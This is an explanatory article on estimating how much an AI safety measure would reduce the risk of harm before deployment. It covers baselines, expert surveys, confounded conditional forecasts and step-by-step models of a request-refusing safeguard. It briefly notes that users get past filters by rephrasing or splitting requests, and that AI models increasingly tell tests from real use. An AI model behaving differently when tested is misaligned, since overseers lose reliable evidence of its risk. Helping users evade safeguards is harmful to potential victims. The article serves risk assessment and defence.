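# Estimating how much a safety measure would lower the risk of an AI harm before it is deployed

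## What it means for a measure to lower a risk

The risk reduction from a safety measure is how much less probable a harm would be with the measure than without it. Harms from AI include large cyberattacks, the use of AI to build weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. A measure is any action that makes such a harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot or a law that requires developers to test a model before release. Developers, regulators and funders have to choose among measures, usually before anyone has seen their effects.

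Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, commit to specifying how much risk of large-scale harm they will accept, deciding on that basis whether to go ahead with a model, and applying mitigations that keep the risk acceptable. To meet these commitments, a company needs some idea of how much its mitigations lower the risk.

Good evidence of how much a measure lowers a risk is scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management "remains limited", partly because of a lack of incident reporting. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that dozens of governance instruments are in use but that they rarely include measurement of their effectiveness.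 Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that existing assessment practices cannot support a quantitative evaluation of mitigations.

### The basic quantities

An estimate first needs a harm event, which is an outcome with a threshold and a period, defined precisely enough that people could later agree whether it happened. "A cyberattack that relies on AI causes more than $1 billion of damage in a given year" comes much closer to this than "AI causes a disaster." Legislators have begun to write such thresholds. Jackson and colleagues describe California's Senate Bill 53 as concerning risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

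The second is a baseline, meaning what would happen without the measure. It includes whatever other companies, governments and potential victims would do anyway, so it is neither the world as it stands today nor a world without precautions. The statistician Paul Holland made the general point in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, even if that other cause is only the absence of the first.

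With a harm event and a baseline in hand, two conditional probabilities follow, a conditional probability being the probability of one thing given another. Let p₀ be the probability of the harm event without the measure and p₁ its probability with the measure. (Both describe what would happen if someone put the measure in place or left it out, which can differ from what an observer should predict on hearing that someone had done so.) Then:

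- absolute risk reduction = p₀ − p₁, in percentage points
- relative risk reduction = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀
- residual risk = p₁

Suppose a harm event has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and a measure would lower that to 1.5%. The absolute risk reduction is 0.5 percentage points, and the relative risk reduction is 0.5 divided by 2, or 25%. The residual risk is 1.5% a year, so most of the risk remains. Over 200 years at these rates, one would expect four events without the measure and three with it, so the measure averts one event per 200 years of use. This figure is the reciprocal of the absolute reduction (1 / 0.005 = 200). Conditions are not expected to stay constant for two centuries, but the figure helps show the size of the benefit.

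The size of a reduction also depends on the period it covers, so a quoted reduction means little unless the period is stated. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one event in ten years is about 18.3% without the measure and 14.0% with it. Over ten years, the same measure gives an absolute reduction of 4.3 percentage points and a relative reduction of 23%.

A relative reduction on its own leaves out how large the risk was to begin with. Here is the same 25% cut on three baselines:

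| Annual risk without the measure | Annual risk with it | Absolute reduction | Years of use per event averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 5 points | 20 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 200 |
| 0.02% | 0.015% | 0.005 points | 20,000 |

An advocate could say that the measures in the top and bottom rows both cut the risk by a quarter, but if the harm is equally bad in each case, the top one prevents a thousand times as much expected harm.

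People do confuse relative and absolute changes in risk, sometimes with serious consequences. In 1995, media reports and letters to doctors in the United Kingdom warned that third-generation contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was 0.014 percentage points, or roughly one extra clot for every 7,000 women. Many women stopped taking the pill, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed, according to *Words or numbers?*, a review of how to communicate the side effects of medicines.

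The way a risk reduction is expressed can also influence doctors. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 68% of doctors agreed that a drug was effective when they read that it lowered mortality by 2 percentage points. When other doctors saw the same change as a relative reduction, 94% agreed. Farmer and colleagues also ran an experiment on the BBC news website, using a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers were told that the risk fell from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100, and others only that it fell by 50%. When asked for the higher of the two absolute risks, the second group had a median error of 11 percentage points, compared with zero for the first. The comparison slightly favours the first group, who only had to remember the figure, while the second had to infer it. People who hear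 about a safety measure only in relative terms also have to infer the absolute risks.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about AI risks with and without further mitigations. The survey ran over three rounds, in which the experts saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. In the "business as usual" baseline, organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no further mitigations specific to AI. Under this baseline, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of leading, within five years, to a catastrophic outcome such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, they still put five types above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

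The panel expected mitigations to help but still leave a large risk. The drop from 18 to five doesn't show how much each risk fell, because a decrease from 10.5% to 9.5% crosses the 10% line just as a halving can. The comparison also covers a bundle of mitigations, so it doesn't show how much any one of them helped. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

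### Less likely, or less severe

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from an international safety standard, in which risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A measure can lower risk by reducing either. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides the calculation further, into how often someone or something starts a dangerous sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to completion, and how much harm results. A measure that deters attackers reduces how often attacks start, and one that makes attacks fail reduces the chance that they run to completion. Backups that let a hospital recover within a day reduce the resulting harm but may not change the other two quantities.

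Engineers often draw this as a "bow-tie", with the critical event at the knot, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Touzet and colleagues give an example in which people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. Limits on the agent's computing power are a preventive barrier on the left, and a shutdown protocol agreed in advance by several countries is a mitigative barrier on the right. Bengio and colleagues emphasize mitigation because they expect prevention to fail sometimes. They recommend no particular policy, but they describe stronger infrastructure and better capacity to respond as ways for societies to cope with the consequences.

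When a harm event is defined by a threshold, a measure that only reduces severity can also change the event's probability. Suppose the event is an attack that kills more than 50 people, and better emergency care would cut the toll of a typical attack from 80 to 40. The care prevents no attacks, but it lowers the probability of the event because attacks that would have passed the threshold no longer do. If the event is instead an attack that kills more than a million people, a measure that cuts the toll from ten million to two million saves eight million lives without changing the probability. An estimator who reports only the change in probability will miss that entire benefit, so it is usually worth reporting expected harm (probability multiplied by severity, summed over the possible outcomes) as well.

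### Efficacy and effectiveness

AI safety needs medicine's distinction between efficacy, which is how well a treatment works under test conditions, and effectiveness, which is how well it works in ordinary use. *Tempering implementation optimism*, a paper on health research, explains that a hospital trial with precise dosing and close supervision shows whether a drug can work, while a study of patients with other illnesses, varied habits and typical medical care shows whether it does work in practice. *When Pills Get a Pass and Lifestyle Treatments Don't* calls the benefit lost between test conditions and ordinary use the "implementation gap".

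A filter might stop 90% of dangerous requests in a developer's tests. If half of the people who might cause the harm use a different model without the filter, it stops at most 45% of the relevant requests. Some of the people who do face the filter will get around it. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A person whose request is blocked may also cause the same harm without AI. The test result therefore doesn't show how much the filter would lower the risk, meaning the probability that the harm occurs in the world.

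Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evaluation gap" for AI systems as a whole, where performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. One reason, which has no counterpart in drug trials, is that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer may be measuring behaviour that occurs only in the test.

### Why nobody can observe the reduction

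Nobody can observe how much a measure lowers a risk, even once the measure is in force. Holland called this obstacle the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". It applies to any unit that might receive a treatment, such as a pupil who might take a new arithmetic course. The effect of the course is the pupil's score at the end of the year with it, minus the score the same pupil would have had at the same time without it. The pupil takes one course or the other, so one of the two scores never exists.

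Holland described two ways round this, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. His "scientific solution" assumes that things stay the same. For example, someone who flicks a switch and sees a light come on concludes that the switch did it, because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. The statistical solution estimates an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit, by treating some units, leaving others alone and comparing the two groups, as randomised drug trials do. For a common AI harm, such as fraud against individual customers, a company could do something similar by giving a safeguard to some accounts and not to others.

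For a rare harm on the scale of a society, the unit is the whole world, so we cannot compare worlds that adopt the measure with worlds that do not. Waiting to see what happens barely helps. In the 2% example, the chance of twenty years without an event is 67% if the measure does nothing and 74% if it lowers the annual risk to 1.5% as hoped. Twenty years without an event would therefore favour the hypothesis that it works by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. An event in the first year would also be little evidence that the measure had failed, since the risk that year would be 1.5% even if it worked.

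Holland's two solutions are even weaker for AI. The statistical solution needs many cases, and Touzet and colleagues point to the lack of historical data on AI as a main source of uncertainty. The scientific solution needs stability, but AI systems change quickly. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length grows three to eight times within a year, so last year's systems are a poor guide to what this year's would have done without a safety measure.

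People also adapt to safeguards. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a program that detects phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. Attackers learn from their first 100 failures and design the next attempt accordingly. A simple risk model that treats every attack as an independent draw from the same distribution therefore understates the chance that one eventually succeeds. A safeguard may become less effective over time than its early record suggests.

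Jackson and colleagues expect it to become steadily harder to find attacks that people carried out without AI, as AI becomes part of ordinary operations in ways outsiders cannot see. Those attacks are the baseline for measuring uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from access to an AI system. A measure that only restricts access can remove no more risk than the access adds, so without an estimate of uplift it is hard to set even an upper limit on how much the measure would lower the risk. Jackson and colleagues think researchers may have to recruit participants and compare their performance with and without AI.

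### Estimating anyway

Even so, decision-makers need an estimate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave people exposed. Money and staff are also limited, so funding one measure means leaving another unfunded, and choosing between them involves an estimate even if no one writes it down.

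Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two measures against equally severe harms. One would halve an annual risk of 0.1%, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points. The other would cut an annual risk of 4% by a tenth, a reduction of 0.4 percentage points. The second would prevent eight times as much expected harm, even though halving a risk sounds more impressive. It would still be the better choice if its estimated effect were five times too high, so a rough estimate is enough here. When two options are closer, a rough estimate may not show which is better.

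Touzet and colleagues favour quantification but warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially numbers that look precise. Reporting a range with its assumptions is safer than reporting a single figure. The evidence for such a range comes from models of how the harm could occur, tests of the measure, experience in other fields, and the judgement of experts, whose accuracy can also be measured. Expert judgement cannot simply make up for gaps in the other sources because, as Jackson and colleagues observe, experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no evaluations or past incidents to start from.

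## Stating the measure, the baseline and the harm

Suppose someone asks two experts how much mandatory testing of AI models would reduce the risk of an AI-enabled cyberattack. One answers 5% and the other 50%, but they may not disagree. The first might be imagining a rule that developers fill in a form, and counting any attack that does at least $1 million of damage. The second might be imagining inspectors who can block a release, and counting only attacks that bring down a national power grid. To get comparable answers, the person asking has to specify the measure, what would happen without it, and which harm counts over what period.

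The survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues is a useful case to work through because they published the survey's wording, results and many of the experts' written comments.

### One survey, two scenarios

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over repeated rounds. The three rounds were in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

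For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no further mitigations specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations". The experts were told only that, in the second scenario, organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

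The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm, for example through deception or weapons design. "Competitive dynamics" covers races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
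|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 points | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 points | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 points | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 points | 58% |

So the experts expected reasonable effort to remove roughly 40% to 60% of the catastrophic risk in each of these areas. The reductions are approximate because the published figures with mitigations are whole numbers, and even the 21.5% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%.

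Average severity also fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, but this is hard to interpret because the levels are unevenly spaced. "Minor" financial harm starts at $10,000, "severe" at $100 million and "catastrophic" at $100 billion. The average falls by 0.1 if an expert moves ten of their 100 points from catastrophic to severe, but also if they move ten from minor to negligible, which saves almost nothing by comparison.

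The largest falls in percentage points came in risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons, which their design cannot tell apart: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, mitigations may already be under way, or high numbers may have more room to fall (a risk of 7% cannot fall by 10 points). Relative reductions partly correct for the difference in room to fall, because a measure that halves every risk scores 50% whatever the starting point. The relative reduction for competitive dynamics stands out, at 58%. Some of this may come from how the scenario is defined. The risk is that companies and governments race ahead and neglect safety, but the scenario has them making sensible efforts on safety, which rules out part of the risk by assumption.

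### Who does what, and how strictly

Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short. They worried that details, such as a percentage of GDP to spend, would anchor experts on numbers whose practical meaning was unclear. They also thought that a fully specified scenario would build in policy assumptions that experts might reasonably dispute. They acknowledge that, as a result, different experts may have imagined different packages of policies.

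The experts' comments suggest that they had different mitigations in mind. One expert, writing about AI systems that pursue their own goals, counted on methods for detecting such systems and on slower AI progress. Another, writing about cyberattacks, thought the pragmatic mitigation was for all sides to acquire the same capabilities and reach a sort of equilibrium. A comment on power centralization assumed that mitigations would target safety but not competition between companies. The average of such answers fairly summarizes what the panel expected from sensible effort in general, but it does not estimate the effect of any particular policy. Saeri and colleagues list among their limitations that they did not ask which mitigations would work.

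A researcher who wants the effect of one policy can avoid the anchoring problem by specifying who has to do what, from what date, and what happens to those who refuse, instead of giving a budget. Small details in the definition can decide whether a measure counts as having happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public who regularly make forecasts. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days later, the US government issued a directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive did not meet the institute's criterion because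 Anthropic had already released both models.

The wording should also make clear whether the estimate assumes that everyone complies. An estimate that assumes full compliance is closer to efficacy, while one that allows for patchy enforcement and for attackers who switch to other tools is closer to effectiveness. A comparison of two measures is meaningless if only one of the estimates assumes full compliance.

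### What would happen otherwise

Business as usual is an easy baseline to describe, but it probably would not continue even without a new push on safety. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict an AI release by 2030, and companies will presumably add their own safeguards.

The choice of baseline can more than double the estimated reduction in risk. Suppose the risk over five years would be 20% if current practices stayed the same, 15% with the precautions people are likely to take anyway, and 12% if a new measure were added to those precautions. The reduction is 8 percentage points compared with current practices, but 3 points compared with the likely future. A funder of the new measure needs the 3-point figure, because the other 5 points would come without their money. The 8-point figure shows how much the new measure and the other precautions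 together reduce the risk. A survey can ask for both figures, as long as nobody credits the whole 8 points to the new measure.

A separate question is whether to compare AI with a world that lacks it. One of the Delphi experts asked whether harm meant an absolute amount or a "causal contrast with some non-AI status quo", and gave a medical example. Doctors use a statistical formula to estimate kidney function, and some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die. Without the formula, doctors might use an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover, so abandoning the formula might save few of them. The number of deaths to blame on the formula therefore depends on what doctors would have done instead.

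Another expert made a similar point about jobs. If a million software engineers who earn $100,000 a year lose a year's work, they lose $100 billion in pay, which is catastrophic on the study's scale. Yet this could happen in a future that is good for society overall. Estimates for a safety measure should usually compare two worlds with AI, one with the measure and one without, and the wording should make clear whether gains elsewhere offset the losses.

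### Which harm, and over how long

The estimated risk of an AI disaster depends heavily on the threshold for what counts as one. In forecasts from the LEAP panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, the median for 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. "The risk of an AI disaster" could refer to either, and a safety measure might greatly lower one risk while barely affecting the other.

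Saeri and colleagues needed one scale for 24 different risks, so they defined each level of severity across ten types of harm. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss or a global loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. This can understate a measure's benefit. Suppose there is a 5% chance of more than a million deaths and an independent 10% chance of a global loss of privacy. The chance of a catastrophic outcome is then 14.5%. A measure that prevents all the deaths but does nothing to protect privacy lowers that chance only to 10%.

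Some experts also read the financial threshold differently. In several comments, they spread the $100 billion over five years and argued that scams and cyberattacks involving AI already exceed $20 billion a year. Adding up ordinary losses this way makes the catastrophe nearly certain with or without mitigations, while counting only a single enormous loss makes it a rare event that mitigations might prevent. An average over experts who read the threshold in different ways doesn't estimate the probability of either. Another expert asked how to classify a loss between $10 billion, where "severe" stopped, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" began. Saeri and colleagues had raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot because some existing harms already passed $10 billion a year, and they accepted the gap to avoid adding a sixth level.

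It helps to name who will decide whether the harm has happened. LEAP's cybercrime forecasts used the losses that victims report to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Anyone can look up this figure, which prevents most arguments about the outcome. But a published figure can be a poor guide to the harm. If a safety measure made victims more willing to report fraud, recorded losses could rise even as real losses fell.

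The estimate should cover a period that starts when the measure takes effect. Suppose a law halves a small, steady annual risk but is in force for only the last two years of a five-year period. The risk over the five years falls by about 20%, so a reader who sees only that figure will think the law is much weaker than it is.

### Risk if a measure is adopted, and risk because it is adopted

A question can specify all of this and still produce a misleading answer. A forecaster asked for the risk "if the government adopts the measure" may reasonably treat adoption as evidence about the rest of the world, but the person choosing a measure wants to know what adoption would cause.

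*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (dynomight, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of nuclear war on the condition that the US president orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Forecasters would consider the danger of direct combat between American and Russian forces, but also that a president who gave such an order was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things. The forecast therefore mixes the effect of the no-fly zone with what the order reveals about the president. In statistical notation, the forecast is P(A | B), the probability of A after observing B, while the decision-maker needs P(A | do(B)), the probability of A after someone brings B about.

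Safety measures are especially prone to this, because people tend to adopt them when they are worried. Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be high or low. Without a certain measure, the probability of the harm event is 10% if the danger is high and 2% if it is low. The measure halves both, to 5% and 1%. Governments can partly tell how high the danger is, so they adopt the measure 80% of the time when it is high and 20% of the time when it is low.

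High and low danger are equally likely, so if a forecaster learns that governments have adopted the measure, the chance that danger is high goes up to 80%. If they have not, it drops to 20%. The two forecasts are then:

- risk if governments adopt the measure = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%
- risk if they do not = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If governments always adopted the measure, whatever the danger, the risk would be 3% (halfway between 5% and 1%), and if they never did, it would be 6%. The measure therefore halves the risk, but subtracting one forecast from the other makes it appear to add 0.6 percentage points, so a decision-maker who relied on the two forecasts would reject it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, describes a society that bases its decisions on such forecasts and chooses wrongly for the same reason.

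The forecaster in this example knows every probability exactly, and both forecasts are correct. Better experts, or more of them, would give the same 4.2% and 3.6%, because the problem is the choice of what to forecast.

The error can also go the other way. Here is the same measure, which always halves the risk, under different habits of adoption:

| Adoption when danger is high | Adoption when danger is low | Forecast with the measure | Forecast without it | Apparent effect |
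|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4.2% | 3.6% | risk rises by 17% |
| 60% | 40% | 3.4% | 5.2% | risk falls by 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.0% | 6.0% | risk falls by 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 1.8% | 8.4% | risk falls by 79% |

The bottom row could describe a measure that well-run countries adopt first, and those countries would have faced less danger even without it. Only the 50% row gives the right answer, because there the decision to adopt is unrelated to the danger.

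### A real contrast: slow and rapid AI progress

The LEAP panel has made forecasts with the same structure. Its experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

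| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Part of the gap in the bottom row, which is 8 percentage points or four-fifths of the risk, is probably an effect of speed. Forecasters on both sides wrote that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But a world with rapid progress is likely to differ in other ways too, so the gap can't all be taken as the benefit of slowing AI down. If rivalry between great powers drives both fast development and reckless use, a policy that slowed the technology would leave the rivalry in place, along with some of the danger. The institute claims only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the additional risk.

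Slow progress is also an outcome that nobody can simply choose. It could come from a treaty, a war that cut off the supply of computer chips, or researchers running out of ideas, and the risk would presumably differ in each case. Even if speed caused the whole gap, a real policy would remove only part of it. A policy that lowered the chance of rapid progress from 30% to 25%, and raised the chance of slow progress to match, would cut the risk through 2100 by 5% of the 8-point gap, or 0.4 points.

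A forecast also needs some way to tell which scenario came about. In 2025, LEAP asked forecasters what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each of these scenarios as the best match for events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) criticised the institute for reporting the answers as probabilities. A forecaster could expect 23% of the panel to pick rapid progress and still be sure that most would pick moderate progress, so their answer of 23% would not be the probability of a rapid scenario.

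### Wordings that reduce the problem

The simplest remedy is to state a reason for adopting the measure that is unrelated to the danger. The question might begin, "Suppose that a coin toss on 1 January 2028 decides whether the EU adopts this rule." Experts may find the premise silly, but they can no longer infer from the rule's adoption that officials have seen something frightening. In the worked example, this wording would produce estimates of 3% and 6%.

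A fixed decision from outside can serve the same purpose and sound more natural. For example, a court might uphold or strike down a rule on a technical point about how parliament passed it. The reason for the decision has to be unrelated to the risk, because a decision made in response to an AI accident would bring the problem back.

Another option is to hold the danger fixed. Experts estimate the risk with and without the measure, first assuming the danger is high and then assuming it is low. The researcher then averages these estimates, weighting them by the overall chance of high and low danger. If the risk is 10% without the measure and 5% with it when danger is high, 2% and 1% when danger is low, and both levels of danger are equally likely, the averages are 6% and 3%. This method requires the researcher to think of everything that affects both adoption and harm, which is much harder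 outside a made-up example.

Researchers can also ask for the effect directly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts of the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and separately asked respondents for the marginal effect of six named policies on economic growth and on the share of people in the labour force. Respondents are less likely to misread a direct question, but researchers can't check the answers against events the way they can check a forecast whose condition comes true.

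Timing matters too, as a dispute about prediction markets shows. People in these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and a conditional market refunds everyone unless a stated decision goes ahead. dynomight imagines a market where contracts pay out if a coin lands heads, and the organiser will flip only the coin whose contracts trade at the higher price. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B. If someone discovers that B always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips A instead, and B's buyers get their money back. Their bets therefore mostly stand only when B always lands heads. When someone ran this market, traders bid B well above A.

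In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson, who has long proposed using such markets to guide decisions, accepts that these prices are badly biased. He says the bias arises when new information comes out after forecasters have committed themselves but before someone decides. He would avoid it by announcing the time of the decision just beforehand and by letting people with inside information trade. If the time is uncertain, he would run a fresh market before each possible decision, with "wait" as an option. dynomight had already granted in the original post that the flaw can be fixed, but that any fix has drawbacks.

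The same sequence can distort a survey. If experts are asked in January to estimate the risk given that a law passes by December, they have to allow for the possibility that an accident in June leads parliament to pass it. Asking them just before the vote, and telling them what the officials know, removes much of this distortion with little extra work. It doesn't help if the officials keep their reasons secret.

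A real lottery is the most thorough solution. dynomight proves that no system of payouts can make traders bid their true beliefs if a low enough price always cancels the bet. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) avoids this problem by giving every option some chance of being chosen, however poor its forecast. The option with the best forecast can still get most of the probability. A regulator could use a lottery to decide which companies face a new inspection first, but governments are unlikely to decide on a treaty that way, so for the largest measures the lottery will usually have to be hypothetical.

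### A checklist for a well-formed question

The examples on the right fit together into one complete question.

| Point to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Who acts, and on whom? | The European Union, on every company that sells a general-purpose AI model there |
| What do they require, and how strictly? | Each model must pass an independent test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the company cannot sell a model that fails |
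| From when? | 1 July 2028 |
| Does everyone comply? | No: allow for weak enforcement and for attackers who use other models |
| What happens otherwise? | The EU adds no such test, and companies and other governments respond as you would expect |
| What decides whether the measure goes ahead? | A coin toss on 1 January 2028 |
| Which harm counts, and is it one event or a total? | A single cyberattack that does more than $10 billion of damage worldwide, whether or not the attackers used AI |
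| Who judges whether it happened? | An insurance-industry body that the question names |
| Over what period? | 1 July 2028 to 30 June 2031 |
| What should the expert report? | The probability of the harm if the coin favours the test, and the probability if it does not |

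## Tracing where a measure interrupts the path to harm

The effect of a measure is hard to estimate directly, even when the question is well formed. An estimator can instead list the steps that lead to the harm, assign each a probability, and work out which steps the measure would change and by how much.

### Splitting a harm into steps

An event tree starts from one event and branches forward in time. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree that begins when a company releases an AI model that can write convincing phishing messages. It then branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect those attacks, and, if they don't, whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The probability at each step depends on the earlier steps, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of its outcome. If there is a 50% chance that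 criminals adapt the model, a 20% chance that defences then miss the attacks, and a 5% chance that the attackers then compromise infrastructure, the chance of the worst outcome is 0.5%. Better detection that cut the chance of a miss to 10% would cut the chance of the worst outcome to 0.25%.

A fault tree works backward from the harm to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers look for the smallest combinations that are enough to cause the harm, called minimal cut sets, because these are the most direct routes to it.

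*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a gang of about ten people with no useful help from AI. The gang breaks into small and medium-sized companies, steals and encrypts their data, and demands a ransom.

| Step | Chance of success, given the steps before |
|---|---|
| Get in through a flaw in an internet-facing system | 60% |
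| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Encrypt the data | 80% |

The attack needs a few other steps, but those nearly always succeed. Multiplying the five probabilities gives an overall success rate of 11%. About three in ten victims then pay.

When an attack needs every step, halving the chance of any one step halves the chance of the whole attack. Backups that the gang cannot reach might cut the chance of the last step from 80% to 40%, which would help as much as cutting the second step from 50% to 25%. The measure that lowers the overall risk most is therefore the one that makes the largest proportional cut, not the largest cut in percentage points.

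A measure that blocks one way of completing a step lowers the risk less when the attacker has another. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of an attacker who can enter a network by tricking an employee or exploiting a flaw in software. If the attacker tries both, with independent chances of 30% and 40%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58%. Staff training that halves the chance of tricking an employee, from 30% to 15%, lowers the total only to 49%, a relative reduction of 16%.

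A Bayesian network can combine both kinds of step. It is a diagram of boxes, each standing for an event or a quantity, with arrows from causes to whatever they influence. Each box comes with probabilities for every combination of its causes. Unlike a simple tree, a network can easily represent a factor that affects several steps, such as an attacker's skill.

### A formula for the reduction

Consider a company that runs an AI model on its own servers and sells access to it online. The harm event is a single cyber incident that does at least $500 million of damage, and its probability is 2% a year if the company does nothing more. The company could add a safeguard that detects and refuses requests for help with attacks. For a small risk like this one:

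relative reduction = share of the risk on the affected route × coverage × fraction blocked × fraction not displaced

The values below are illustrative.

| Quantity | Value | What it means here |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk on the affected route | 0.5 | Half of the risk comes from attackers who would use this service |
| Coverage | 0.9 | The safeguard sees 90% of that half; the rest goes through, say, an old version that lacks it |
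| Fraction blocked | 0.8 | The safeguard stops 80% of the attempts it sees |
| Fraction not displaced | 0.4 | Of the attacks it stops, 40% never happen and 60% do the same harm by another route |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 of these incidents without the safeguard, attackers used the service in 500. The safeguard would have seen 450 of those and stopped 360. But in 216 of the 360, the attackers would have done the same damage some other way, for example with another company's model. The safeguard would therefore have prevented 144 of the 1,000 incidents, a relative reduction of 14.4%. The annual risk falls from 2% to about 1.71%, even though the safeguard blocks 80% of the attempts it sees.

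The formula gives the expected number of incidents, which is almost the same as the probability of at least one only when the risk is small. If incidents occur independently and the annual risk is 60%, preventing 14.4% of them lowers the risk only to 54%, a relative reduction of 9%.

Each value should give more weight to the attackers who are more likely to cause the harm. Suppose nine in ten of the people who try to misuse the service are amateurs, who account for a tenth of the risk, and the rest are professionals. If the safeguard stops 95% of the amateurs and 50% of the professionals, it stops about 90% of the people who try. Weighted by risk, however, the fraction blocked is about 55%, and the formula should use that figure.

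An attempt also has to include everything that one attacker tries. If the safeguard stops each request with 80% probability, an attacker who makes five independent tries has a 67% chance of getting through at least once, so the fraction of attempts blocked is 33%. This value usually comes from tests before release, which therefore need to allow for attackers who keep trying.

### Displacement

In the running example, displacement limits the benefit more than the safeguard's failures do. A safeguard that stopped everything that reached it would raise the reduction from 14.4% to 18%. Cutting displacement from 60% to 30% would raise it to 25.2% with the safeguard unchanged. The company can't easily reduce displacement alone, because the attackers' alternatives depend on what other developers sell or give away.

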